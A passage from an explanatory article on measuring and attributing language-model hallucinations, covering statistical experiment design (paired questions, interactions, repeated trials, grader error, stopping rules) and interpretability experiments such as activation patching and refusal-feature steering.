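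Questions can also resemble one another, which makes the score less precise. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied sets of 100 school mathematics problems, built from templates by changing details. When each problem came from a different template, the score varied from one set to another with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When ten templates supplied ten problems each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. The effect was much smaller for programming tasks, where 40 tasks from two code repositories gave about the same precision as 26 tasks picked at random. A hallucination experiment with 200 questions about the same ten companies could lose a lot of precision or only a little, so the experimenter should count companies as well as questions.

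### Using the same questions in every version

Splitting a hallucination rate between causes depends on differences between versions, and differences have an advantage that single rates lack. If every version uses the same questions, an unusually hard set raises the rate in all of them, and much of the effect cancels out. For versions A and B, with question rates $x_A$ and $x_B$, Miller gives the variance of the difference as

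$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{same questions}} = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{different questions}} - \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A, x_B)}{n}.$$

Miller writes this for two models, but it applies equally to one model under two prompts. Pairing helps more when the same questions are hard for both versions. For example, if each version's per-question rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two versions' rates correlate at 0.5, and trial randomness is negligible, pairing cuts the variance by a third.

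Pairing doesn't reduce the randomness of single trials, so repeating each question helps more in a paired comparison than in estimating a single rate. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is 13.2 percentage points using one trial per question and 7.5 using ten.

To keep the pairs together, the experimenter has to compute the difference for each question and then the standard error of those differences. Computing a separate interval for each version and checking whether the two overlap loses the advantage of pairing. Bowyer and colleagues found that the normal approximation again gave intervals that were too narrow in small paired samples, and they recommend a Bayesian model that accounts for the correlation between paired results.

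### Detecting an interaction

The interaction in the founding-year example was 15 points, computed from all four rates. The chance errors in the four rates add up. With 100 independent trials per version, which here means 400 different questions asked once each, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05(0.95) + 0.30(0.70) + 0.20(0.80) + 0.60(0.40)}{100}} \approx 0.081,$$

or 8 points. The 95% interval for the interaction therefore runs from about −1 to 31 points. An experimenter who happened to observe exactly the true rates would still be unable to rule out that the effects simply add up.

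Statisticians usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With the conventional 5% significance threshold, the true effect must be 2.8 times its standard error. For the interaction, that takes about 230 trials per version, or 920 in all. With 100 trials per version, the chance of detecting the interaction is about 46%.

The average effect of pressure, which is also its Shapley contribution, is much easier to detect than the interaction. It is 32.5 points, and its standard error is half as large because it averages two differences instead of subtracting one from the other. By the same formula, about a dozen trials per version would be enough, compared with 230 for the interaction. The normal approximation is less reliable with so few trials, but the difference would still be large. In general, detecting an interaction half the size of a main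 effect takes about 16 times as many trials as detecting the main effect. An experiment that shows clearly that both pressure and contradiction matter may therefore be far too small to show whether they reinforce each other.

The shares are also less certain than they look. Removing pressure from the version with both causes prevented 67% of the errors, but with 100 trials in each of the two versions, the 95% interval for that share is roughly 49% to 78%.

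Pairing also reduces the standard error of the interaction. Suppose each version gets 1,000 trials, the within-question correlation is 0.5, and a question's true rates in any two versions correlate at 0.75. The standard error then depends on the design as follows.

| Questions per version | Trials each | Different questions in each version | Same questions in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.6 points | 2.0 points |
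| 200 | 5 | 4.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 50 | 20 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 10 | 100 | 18.2 points | 9.7 points |

With 50 questions, the experiment would probably detect the interaction with pairing and probably miss it without. Pairing is not enough with ten questions, because the interaction varies from question to question and ten questions give a poor estimate of its average.

### What repeats alone can reveal

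Building four versions is laborious. Repeating a single version many times instead, and sorting the questions by how often the model errs, can partly separate the causes, within limits that statisticians established in the 1960s.

Suppose the questions fall into $k$ groups, each with its own hallucination rate, and nobody knows the rates or the sizes of the groups. There are $k$ unknown rates and $k-1$ unknown sizes, since the sizes must add up to 100%. With $m$ trials per question, the data consist of the shares of questions with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $m$ errors. These shares also add up to 100%, so they supply $m$ independent numbers. Solving for the unknowns therefore requires

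$$m \ge 2k-1.$$

*Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) derives the condition by this kind of counting and credits Teicher with proving that it is also sufficient. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) cites a 1964 result by Blischke to the same effect. Under this condition, two groups need three trials per question and four need seven.

With too few trials per question, adding more questions cannot determine how hallucination rates are distributed across them. Suppose half the questions have a hallucination rate of 20% and half have a rate of 60%. With two trials each, 40% of questions will show no errors, 40% will show one and 20% will show two. A set in which 80% of questions have a rate of 30% and the other 20% have a rate of 80% produces exactly the same figures. A third trial can separate the two cases, but only with many questions, because three errors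 in a row occur on 11.2% of questions in the first set and 12.4% in the second. Even an experimenter who knew that one of these two descriptions was right would need about 750 questions to tell which.

The condition also assumes that all questions in a group have the same rate. If the rates vary within groups by an unknown amount, more trials are needed. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) proves that for two groups whose rates vary by the same unknown amount, four trials are not always enough, but five almost always are.

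If the rates vary smoothly, the questions may not form groups, and the experimenter can estimate the whole distribution of rates instead. Plotting each question's observed rate exaggerates the differences between questions, because chance adds variation. If every question had a true rate of 30%, the observed rates from ten trials each would still have a standard deviation of 14.5 percentage points.

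A better method finds the distribution of true rates that makes the observed error counts most probable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) analyses its accuracy, measuring error as the average distance the estimated rates would have to move to match the true distribution. For raw observed rates, this error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, however many questions there are. For the better method, it shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, provided the number of questions is very large compared with the number of trials. Quadrupling the trials therefore halves the first error and quarters the second. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, had already achieved the same $1/m$ scaling with a different method, but that method fails when there are more trials per question. They also showed that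 in the worst case no method can have an expected error below $1/(4m)$, which is 2.5 percentage points with ten trials.

With thousands of questions and only a few trials of each, one can estimate how many questions the model nearly always gets wrong without reliably identifying which ones they are.

Still, questions with similar error rates don't necessarily share a mechanism. If a model errs about 60% of the time on each of a third of the questions, pressure might cause the errors on some of them and contradiction on others. Pressure might also produce errors 60% of the time on some questions and 10% on others, so one mechanism would appear as two groups. In Qiu's example from a mathematics benchmark, grouping the problems by subject and difficulty and treating each group as a common source predicted the spread of scores quite well, although the problems had no recorded sources. The formula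 fits any grouping that is associated with different scores.

### When the same error keeps coming back

The results of repeated trials can depend strongly on the question. Models that write code sometimes tell the user to install a software package that doesn't exist, which lets an attacker publish a malicious package under that name. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) reran 500 prompts that had already produced such names, ten times each. According to the security company Socket, 43% of the false names came back in all ten repeats, and about another 15% came back more than once but not every time.

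If every false name had the same chance of recurring, that chance would have to be about 92% for 43% of them to recur ten times out of ten. But then practically every name would have recurred more than once, and about 42% did not. The chance must therefore vary greatly between names, with some almost certain to recur and others very unlikely to. The 43% also applies only to prompts that had already failed once, which favors persistent errors. The models date from 2024 or earlier. A replication announced by OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security foundation, found that five newer models invented package names at rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, close to the 5.2% average for commercial models in the original experiment. Those are overall rates, so they don't show whether recurrence has changed.

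These results limit the use of a simple theorem about repetition. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, prove that if a model answers correctly with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent, then the probability that all $N$ runs fail is

$$(1-p)^N.$$

They tested this on three small tasks, such as copying the seventh word of a sentence. Qwen3-4B got that one right 33% of the time. Ten runs would all fail with a probability of $0.67^{10}$, or about 2%. The measured failure rates followed the theory closely. (They count every reply other than the right word as a hallucination, including "I don't know".)

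The theorem applies to one fixed prompt, so $p$ should not be an average over many questions. If a model always answers a third of the questions correctly and never answers the rest correctly, its average is 33%, but every run fails on the other 67% no matter how many runs there are. The theorem excludes this case by requiring $p$ to be above zero, which an experimenter can't confirm for a question until the model answers it correctly.

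Repetition also doesn't show which answer is right. Rautenberg and Schippkus propose having another model judge each answer several times and taking the majority vote. If a judge accepts a false answer 25% of the time and its votes are independent, a majority of 17 votes accepts it only about 1% of the time. If the judge makes the same mistake on every vote, the majority still accepts it 25% of the time. Their experiment used an artificial judge built to make independent errors, so it doesn't show which case is more realistic.

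Kim and colleagues re-asked questions in new words to label whether a model lacks knowledge or has it but fails to use it, and checked how many paraphrases it takes for the labels to become stable. Labels from about ten paraphrases agreed with labels from all 30 at about 0.8, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels were also fairly stable across sampling settings. Llama's replies had identical wording only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time.

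This makes ten a reasonable default, and Kim and colleagues sensibly advise experimenters to plot the same curve for their own data. But agreement with a pool of 30 paraphrases only tests consistency, since 30 can miss a rare success too. If a model answers correctly in 2% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is 18% in ten attempts and 45% in 30. Most such questions would get the same label from both, and that label would usually be wrong because neither set included a right answer.

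### Errors by the grader

More trials don't correct a faulty grader. Suppose the grader catches a share $s$ of the hallucinations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the other replies. The rate it reports is

$$R' = f + (s-f)R.$$

With $s$ at 95% and $f$ at 5%, the four rates in the founding-year example become 9.5%, 32%, 23% and 59%. The lowest rate nearly doubles while the highest barely changes. The interaction shrinks from 15 points to 13.5, and detecting it takes about 310 trials per version instead of 230.

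An experimenter can estimate $s$ and $f$ by having people check a sample of replies, and then solve the equation for $R$. This correction works better for interactions than for low rates. If people find 5 false alarms among 100 harmless replies, the Wilson interval for $f$ is 2% to 11%. The corrected rate for the version with neither cause could then be anywhere from zero to about 8%, so its share of the errors is almost unknown. The corrected interaction would stay between about 14.5 and 16 points, because the standalone $f$ term cancels when rates are subtracted.

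This cancellation requires the grader to be equally reliable in every version. If the grader flagged 15% of harmless replies when both causes were present and 5% otherwise, it would add a false 4 points to the measured interaction.

Asking the grader repeatedly is a poor substitute for human checks. Zhang and Martinez had seven open models judge whether answers agreed with a reference answer, ten times per answer. On the part of their benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten judgements gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The models mostly repeated their own mistakes, so majority voting would correct few of them. A standard statistical method that infers a grader's error rates from its disagreements with itself did badly for the same reason. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the true value in all 42 tests.

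Zhang and Martinez's own method, which allows for the correlation, did much better but still underestimated errors when the correlation was very high. When the grader was better than chance, adding human labels for a tenth of the answers cut the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 12 percentage points to 3. Zhang and Martinez picked the labeled answers to match the true proportions of right and wrong ones, so a random tenth would probably have helped somewhat less.

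### Why temperature zero does not help

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token, would leave most of the uncertainty in place even if it made the model perfectly repeatable. Commercial services may still vary at this setting, as the Feynman example showed, and *MARO* (2026) cites evidence that model graders also change their verdicts at temperature 0.

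Miller explains why with true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At the ordinary temperature, a single trial has a total variance of 1/4. Variance between questions accounts for 1/12, and repeated trials can average away the rest. At temperature zero, the model gets a question right whenever that chance was above 50% and wrong whenever it was below. The variance between questions therefore rises to 1/4, and repeated trials can't reduce it.

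Always taking the most probable token can reduce the variation between runs, but it can also change the hallucination rate. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that, for Python, 24.7% of the package names that models suggested under ordinary sampling were false, compared with 19.3% when the models always took the most probable token. The spread between runs fell from 0.67 points to zero. Someone whose users get answers at the ordinary temperature needs the first rate, because the second was measured under a different setting.

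When an open model's probabilities are available and the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the experimenter can use the probability of a wrong answer as the question's rate. This is a better way to remove the randomness, and it requires no trials. Miller recommends it, though it doesn't work when the model reasons at length before answering.

### Deciding when to stop

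The calculations so far assume that the experimenter fixes the number of trials in advance. People who can run more trials at any time often check the results first and continue if the effect isn't yet significant. Each check adds another chance of a false positive. If there is no real effect, checking five times at evenly spaced points with the usual 5% threshold will produce a "significant" result about 14% of the time, and checking ten times will do so about 19% of the time. An experimenter who wants to check five times can keep the overall risk near 5% by using a threshold of about 1.6% at each check.

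Stopping at the first hallucination also distorts the estimated rate. Suppose the true rate for a question is 10%, and someone repeats the question until the model hallucinates, then reports one error in however many trials it took. If the error comes on the first trial, the reported rate is 100%. Over many such attempts, the reported rate averages about 26%.

A safer plan is to run a pilot with two or three trials per question in every version, and use it to estimate the within-question correlation and how much the interaction varies between questions. The experimenter then calculates how many questions are needed to detect the smallest interaction that matters, and runs that number regardless of the early results. If the budget is too small for that many questions, the experiment can still measure the average effects of pressure and contradiction, and the experimenter can report the interaction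 as unresolved, with its wide interval.

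## Checking an attribution inside the model

In the founding-year example, removing the demand for a year lowered the hallucination rate from 60% to 20%, and nearly all the prevented hallucinations became abstentions. This suggests that the demand affects whether the model answers, not which year it would give. An experimenter can test this with an open model, whose internal calculations anyone can read and change. If the idea is right, some part of the model should control whether it answers, and the demand should alter that part. Resetting that part to its state without the demand should bring back the abstentions and leave the correct answers unchanged. If the reset also changes which year the model gives, the demand affects more than whether the model answers.

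### Copying a state from one run into another

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called the internal state, and the state of the newest token after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run into another:

1. Run one prompt repeatedly until it has produced a true answer and a false one, and save the internal states of both runs.
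2. Repeat the false run, but at one layer and one step overwrite its state with the state from the correct run.
3. Let the model finish, and grade the answer. If it is now true, the copied state rescued the run.
4. Do the reverse, copying a state from the false run into the correct one, and see whether this spoils the answer.
5. Repeat both tests with states that shouldn't matter, such as one from an unrelated prompt, because overwriting any state may disturb an answer.

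Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, did most of this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers. Akarlar ran 61 prompts 20 times each, and 27 of them (44.3%) produced at least two true and two false continuations. For example, after "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", the model gave the correct answer, Naypyidaw, 3 times and wrong answers such as Yangon 17 times. The patching used eight of these prompts with three trials each, so most of the rates below come from 24 trials.

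| State copied | Into | Outcome counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a false run, best layer | Correct run | Spoiled | 87.5% |
| From a false run, average of all layers | Correct run | Spoiled | 68.5% |
| From a correct run, best layer | False run | Rescued | 33.3% |
| From a correct run, average of all layers | False run | Rescued | 16.0% |
| From a correct run of another prompt | False run | Rescued | 12.5% |
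| From another false run of the same prompt | False run | Rescued | 12.5% |
| None | Fresh run | True | 10.4% |

Akarlar concludes that a model goes from a true answer to a false one easily and recovers with difficulty. The evidence for this is weaker than the gap between 87.5% and 33.3% suggests, because all the controls concern rescue. To interpret the spoiling rate, we would need to know how often a correct run goes wrong when it receives a state from another correct run. As a rough guide, Akarlar's counts for the 27 prompts show that 55% of continuations were false and 32% were true without any patching. The average spoiling rate is only moderately above 55%, and the best rescue rate is about equal to 32%. The 10.4% baseline also looks low, since even the eight prompts with the fewest true continuations had averaged 16% true.

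Small samples add to the problem. Akarlar ran the test at layer 20, just after the first new token, in several parts of the experiment and got rescue rates of 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3%, with spoiling rates from 58.3% to 87.5%. Picking the best of 28 layers also favors lucky results, and Akarlar describes the best-layer figures as exploratory.

The timing of the patch limits what the experiment can show about causes. In 23 of 25 prompts, the true and false runs diverged as soon as the model had written one token, which the software had drawn at random. By the time of the patch, a false run might already contain "Yangon". As Akarlar acknowledges, the experiment therefore tests whether a model can recover from a false start, not why it made one. It doesn't show whether pressure, contradiction or missing knowledge caused the error. If anything, the evidence points to the random draw, which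 belongs in the remainder, as with commitment failures.

Akarlar also tried to predict each prompt's hallucination rate from the model's internal state before it wrote anything. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.78 across all 61 prompts, but the correlation vanished among prompts about invented people and things and among those with a false premise. The state seems to carry information about the kind of prompt, which is less useful for attribution than information about the individual question. Nobody appears to have repeated the patching experiment on a larger model.

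### The switch between answering and abstaining

Researchers studying pressure to answer look for whatever makes a model decline a question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for it in Gemma 2, a family of open models, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks an internal state into many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. They classed players, films, cities and songs as known if the model got at least two facts about them right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones.

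On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter model decline to answer nearly every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

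Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its "can't answer" features are active by default, and "known answer" features suppress them when a name is familiar. The model therefore answers when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines for Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

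The circuit can also fail without any intervention, when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact it was asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Weakening the familiar-name features enough made it decline to answer. By the removal definition, both these features and the missing fact contributed to the error.

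The reverse test was less successful. Activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, so the circuit as described is incomplete. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. *Circuit Tracing* studies circuits in a replacement model, in which more interpretable components stand in for parts of the original, so the researchers have to check the results by intervening in the original model.

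This identifies a place where pressure might act, but doesn't yet measure how much pressure contributes to a hallucination rate. To test this, an experimenter could run each founding-year question with and without the demand for a year, then copy the state of the "can't answer" features from the run without the demand into the run with it. Suppose this lowers the hallucination rate from 60% to 25%, while deleting the demand lowers it to 20%. Then up to 35 points of the demand's 40-point effect would pass through those features. If the rate stayed at 60%, the demand would probably act elsewhere.

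### Later tests in other models

Two later experiments tested whether other models have such a switch, and the results complicate that explanation. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, looked for a direction in the internal state of Qwen3-1.7B that separates refusals from wrong answers, and pushed the state along it once, just before the model wrote the first word of its answer. Each row of the table shows the results for 30 questions and gives the size of the push relative to the typical size of the state.

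| Original reply | Push | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | Away from refusal, 1.2 times | about 7% | 77% | 17% |
| Correct | Away from refusal, 1.2 times | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| Correct | Towards refusal, 0.9 times | 57% | 30% | about 13% |
| Wrong | Towards refusal, 0.9 times | 0–10% | 60–70% | 30% |

The first two rows are good evidence that refusal and knowledge are partly separate. Switching off refusal mostly produced false answers rather than revealing hidden knowledge, and it left nearly all the correct answers unchanged. But in the third row, pushing the model towards refusal turned 30% of the correct answers into wrong ones, so the push affected more than whether the model refused.

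The switch may also do little more than change the opening phrase. With the push towards refusal, 97% of the originally wrong replies began like a refusal, typically with "As", as in "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Only 30% ended as refusals, because the model often went on to give an answer. When Kazei forced the model to begin with those words without changing its internal state, about a third of the replies also became refusals. For this model, an experimenter could learn nearly as much by editing the text as by changing the internal state.

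Qwen3-1.7B also has a different default. It normally attempts an answer, and it declined only questions about events after its training data ended. Adding a demand for an answer to the prompt would therefore suppress few refusals, except on those questions. The same demand could contribute a lot to hallucination in Claude 3.5 Haiku and almost nothing in Qwen3-1.7B.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, worked with ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the score of the most likely token that begins an answer with that of the most likely token that begins an abstention:

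$$\Delta = \text{best answer score} - \text{best abstention score}.$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. On average, $\Delta$ was positive for 27% of questions that had no answer. The experimenters then found that typically about 5% of a model's components move $\Delta$. Components that favor answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that favor abstaining acted later, often too weakly to make $\Delta$ negative.

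Their results suggest that models often answer a question despite containing a usable signal that it is unanswerable. A small classifier that took each part's contribution as a separate input judged answerability correctly 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of $\Delta$. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search on two larger models, of 27 and 35 billion parameters, and trained the same kind of classifier, which again beat the sign of $\Delta$. They did not report removing or amplifying the parts in the larger models. They also did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, which make up much of an ordinary hallucination rate.

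### Signals of truth and drifting associations

Missing knowledge should also leave traces inside a model. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read internal states, to tell true answers from false ones in 12 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They then blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question to everything after them. This flipped the probe's prediction for some answers, which they call question-anchored. The prediction stayed the same for the rest, which they call answer-anchored because the signal seems to come from the answer itself.

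Question-anchored answers were more often correct and more often about popular subjects. Luo, Peng and colleagues infer that a model relies on the link between question and answer when it has the fact, and that otherwise the probe can use only the wording of the answer. If that is right, blocking the question could help identify which errors come from missing knowledge. But the blocking test defines the two groups, so it can't also be evidence that they exist. Deleting the question, or replacing its subject with one from another question, also affected the question-anchored group much more, which is better evidence. Even so, these experiments changed what a probe could detect about an answer the model had already written, not how often the model wrote false answers.

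Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, follow an error as it develops by converting the internal state at each layer into the words it most resembles. In one prompt, the word "river" indicated that "bank" meant a riverbank. Midway through the layers, the state of Qwen3-0.6B still resembled words like "water", but by the last layers it had drifted to "money" and "finance", and the model gave the financial meaning. In another example, a description of the entrepreneur Elon Ganor drifted to Elon Musk.

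Here, learned associations seem to override the prompt. To measure this, Bhatia and colleagues calculate what share of the state's resemblance goes to words that fit the context. In the last layer, this share correlated at −0.86 with errors, all of which they count as hallucinations, across four models of up to 1 billion parameters. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model chooses its next word from the last layer's state, so a state that resembles "money" more than "water" will naturally produce the financial answer. To test whether drift causes the error, an experimenter could copy the state from a middle layer of a run that stays on "river" into a run that drifts, and see whether the answer changes.

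### What would count as two mechanisms

Two features, directions or circuits count as separate mechanisms only if an experimenter can change each one without changing the other, and the changes affect errors differently. In the founding-year example, resetting a pressure mechanism should turn false years into abstentions, but the model should still give the wrong year if forced to answer. Resetting a contradiction mechanism should make a forced answer correct without making the model more likely to abstain when it lacks the answer. Both tests have to succeed, because if only the first does, one mechanism may be a later stage of the other.

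Kazei provides about half of this evidence for refusal and knowledge. Steering the model away from refusal changed its refusals but not its correct answers. Steering it along a direction associated with correctness had no comparable effect, so that direction could not be used for the reverse test. Ferrando and colleagues found evidence against a clean separation. Strengthening the unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in the parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about it. The feature therefore affects both whether the model answers and whether it can recall the answer, which are separate entries in most attributions. The same difficulty arises for pressure and contradiction, because amplifying the units that Gao and colleagues tested seemed to strengthen both.

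An intervention can also show that two kinds of error differ without locating a mechanism for either. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), the experimenters trained models to decline questions that had drawn false answers. Some of these answers were based on what the model associated with the subject, and others were unrelated to those associations. Models trained on the unrelated errors declined only 28% of the questions that drew association-based errors. Training on association-based errors raised this to just 33%. The experimenters attribute this to the varied internal states behind association-based errors, which give the model no consistent pattern to learn.

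### Why patching can mislead

The result of a patching test can depend on its direction. Suppose a false answer depends on two parts of the model. Both are in a "false" state in the false run, and neither is in that state in the correct run.

| Test | If the error needs both parts | If either part is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Reset one part in the false run | The error disappears | The error remains |
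| Insert one false part into the correct run | No error | The error appears |

The same part can therefore appear decisive in one test and irrelevant in the other, just as a cause in the prompt can. The experimenter should run both tests and also change the two parts together, which makes a crossed design inside the model. With an open model, the experimenter can replay one run with the same random draws under all four combinations. This can show whether a particular error needed both parts, which the four hallucination rates could not, although the runs are less closely matched once their words differ.

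Akarlar's results would make sense if several parts of the model each carry the false answer. Inserting one of them into a correct run would often spoil it, but rescuing a false run would require resetting them all. Patching four steps in a row raised the rescue rate from 12.5% to 33.3%, but patching a single step had also reached 33.3% in another part of the experiment, so this is weak support for the explanation.

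Removing a part of a model and amplifying it can also lead to different conclusions about what the part does. When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of the answer-promoting parts by up to three, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered rose from 29.6% to 41.8%. Removing those parts also led to more answers, rather than making the models abstain more. The models flipped from abstaining to answering at a rate of 31.7%, and from answering to abstaining at a rate of 3.4%. The method labels a part "answer-promoting" if it favors answering more strongly on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so removing it mainly damages the model's ability to tell the two apart. An experimenter who removed these parts and saw more hallucinations could mistake them for a safeguard. Nguyen and colleagues also adjusted all the parts together when searching for them, because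 testing one at a time can miss parts that work jointly.

If another component, such as a later layer, takes over the work of a part that the experimenter has removed, the answer stays the same and the removed part wrongly looks irrelevant. In preliminary tests, Akarlar found a direction in the internal state that identified hallucinations with about 80% accuracy, and removed it while the model was writing. The model kept hallucinating, and the signal reappeared in later layers within two or three steps. Later layers may have compensated for the removal, or the direction may have been only a symptom of the error, which later layers picked up again from the text. Blocking the signal in every later layer as well would help to distinguish these explanations. If the hallucinations then stopped, the signal would have been one of their causes.

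Finally, an intervention can break a model instead of revealing how it works. Ferrando and colleagues pushed internal states by about twice their normal size, and Kazei found that at such strengths even a push in a random direction could stop some refusals. Experimenters should therefore compare each push with random pushes of the same size, and use the smallest intended push that has an effect. In Gemma 2 2B, a push of about a third of the state's normal size turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals, while random pushes of that size did so for 3–7%.
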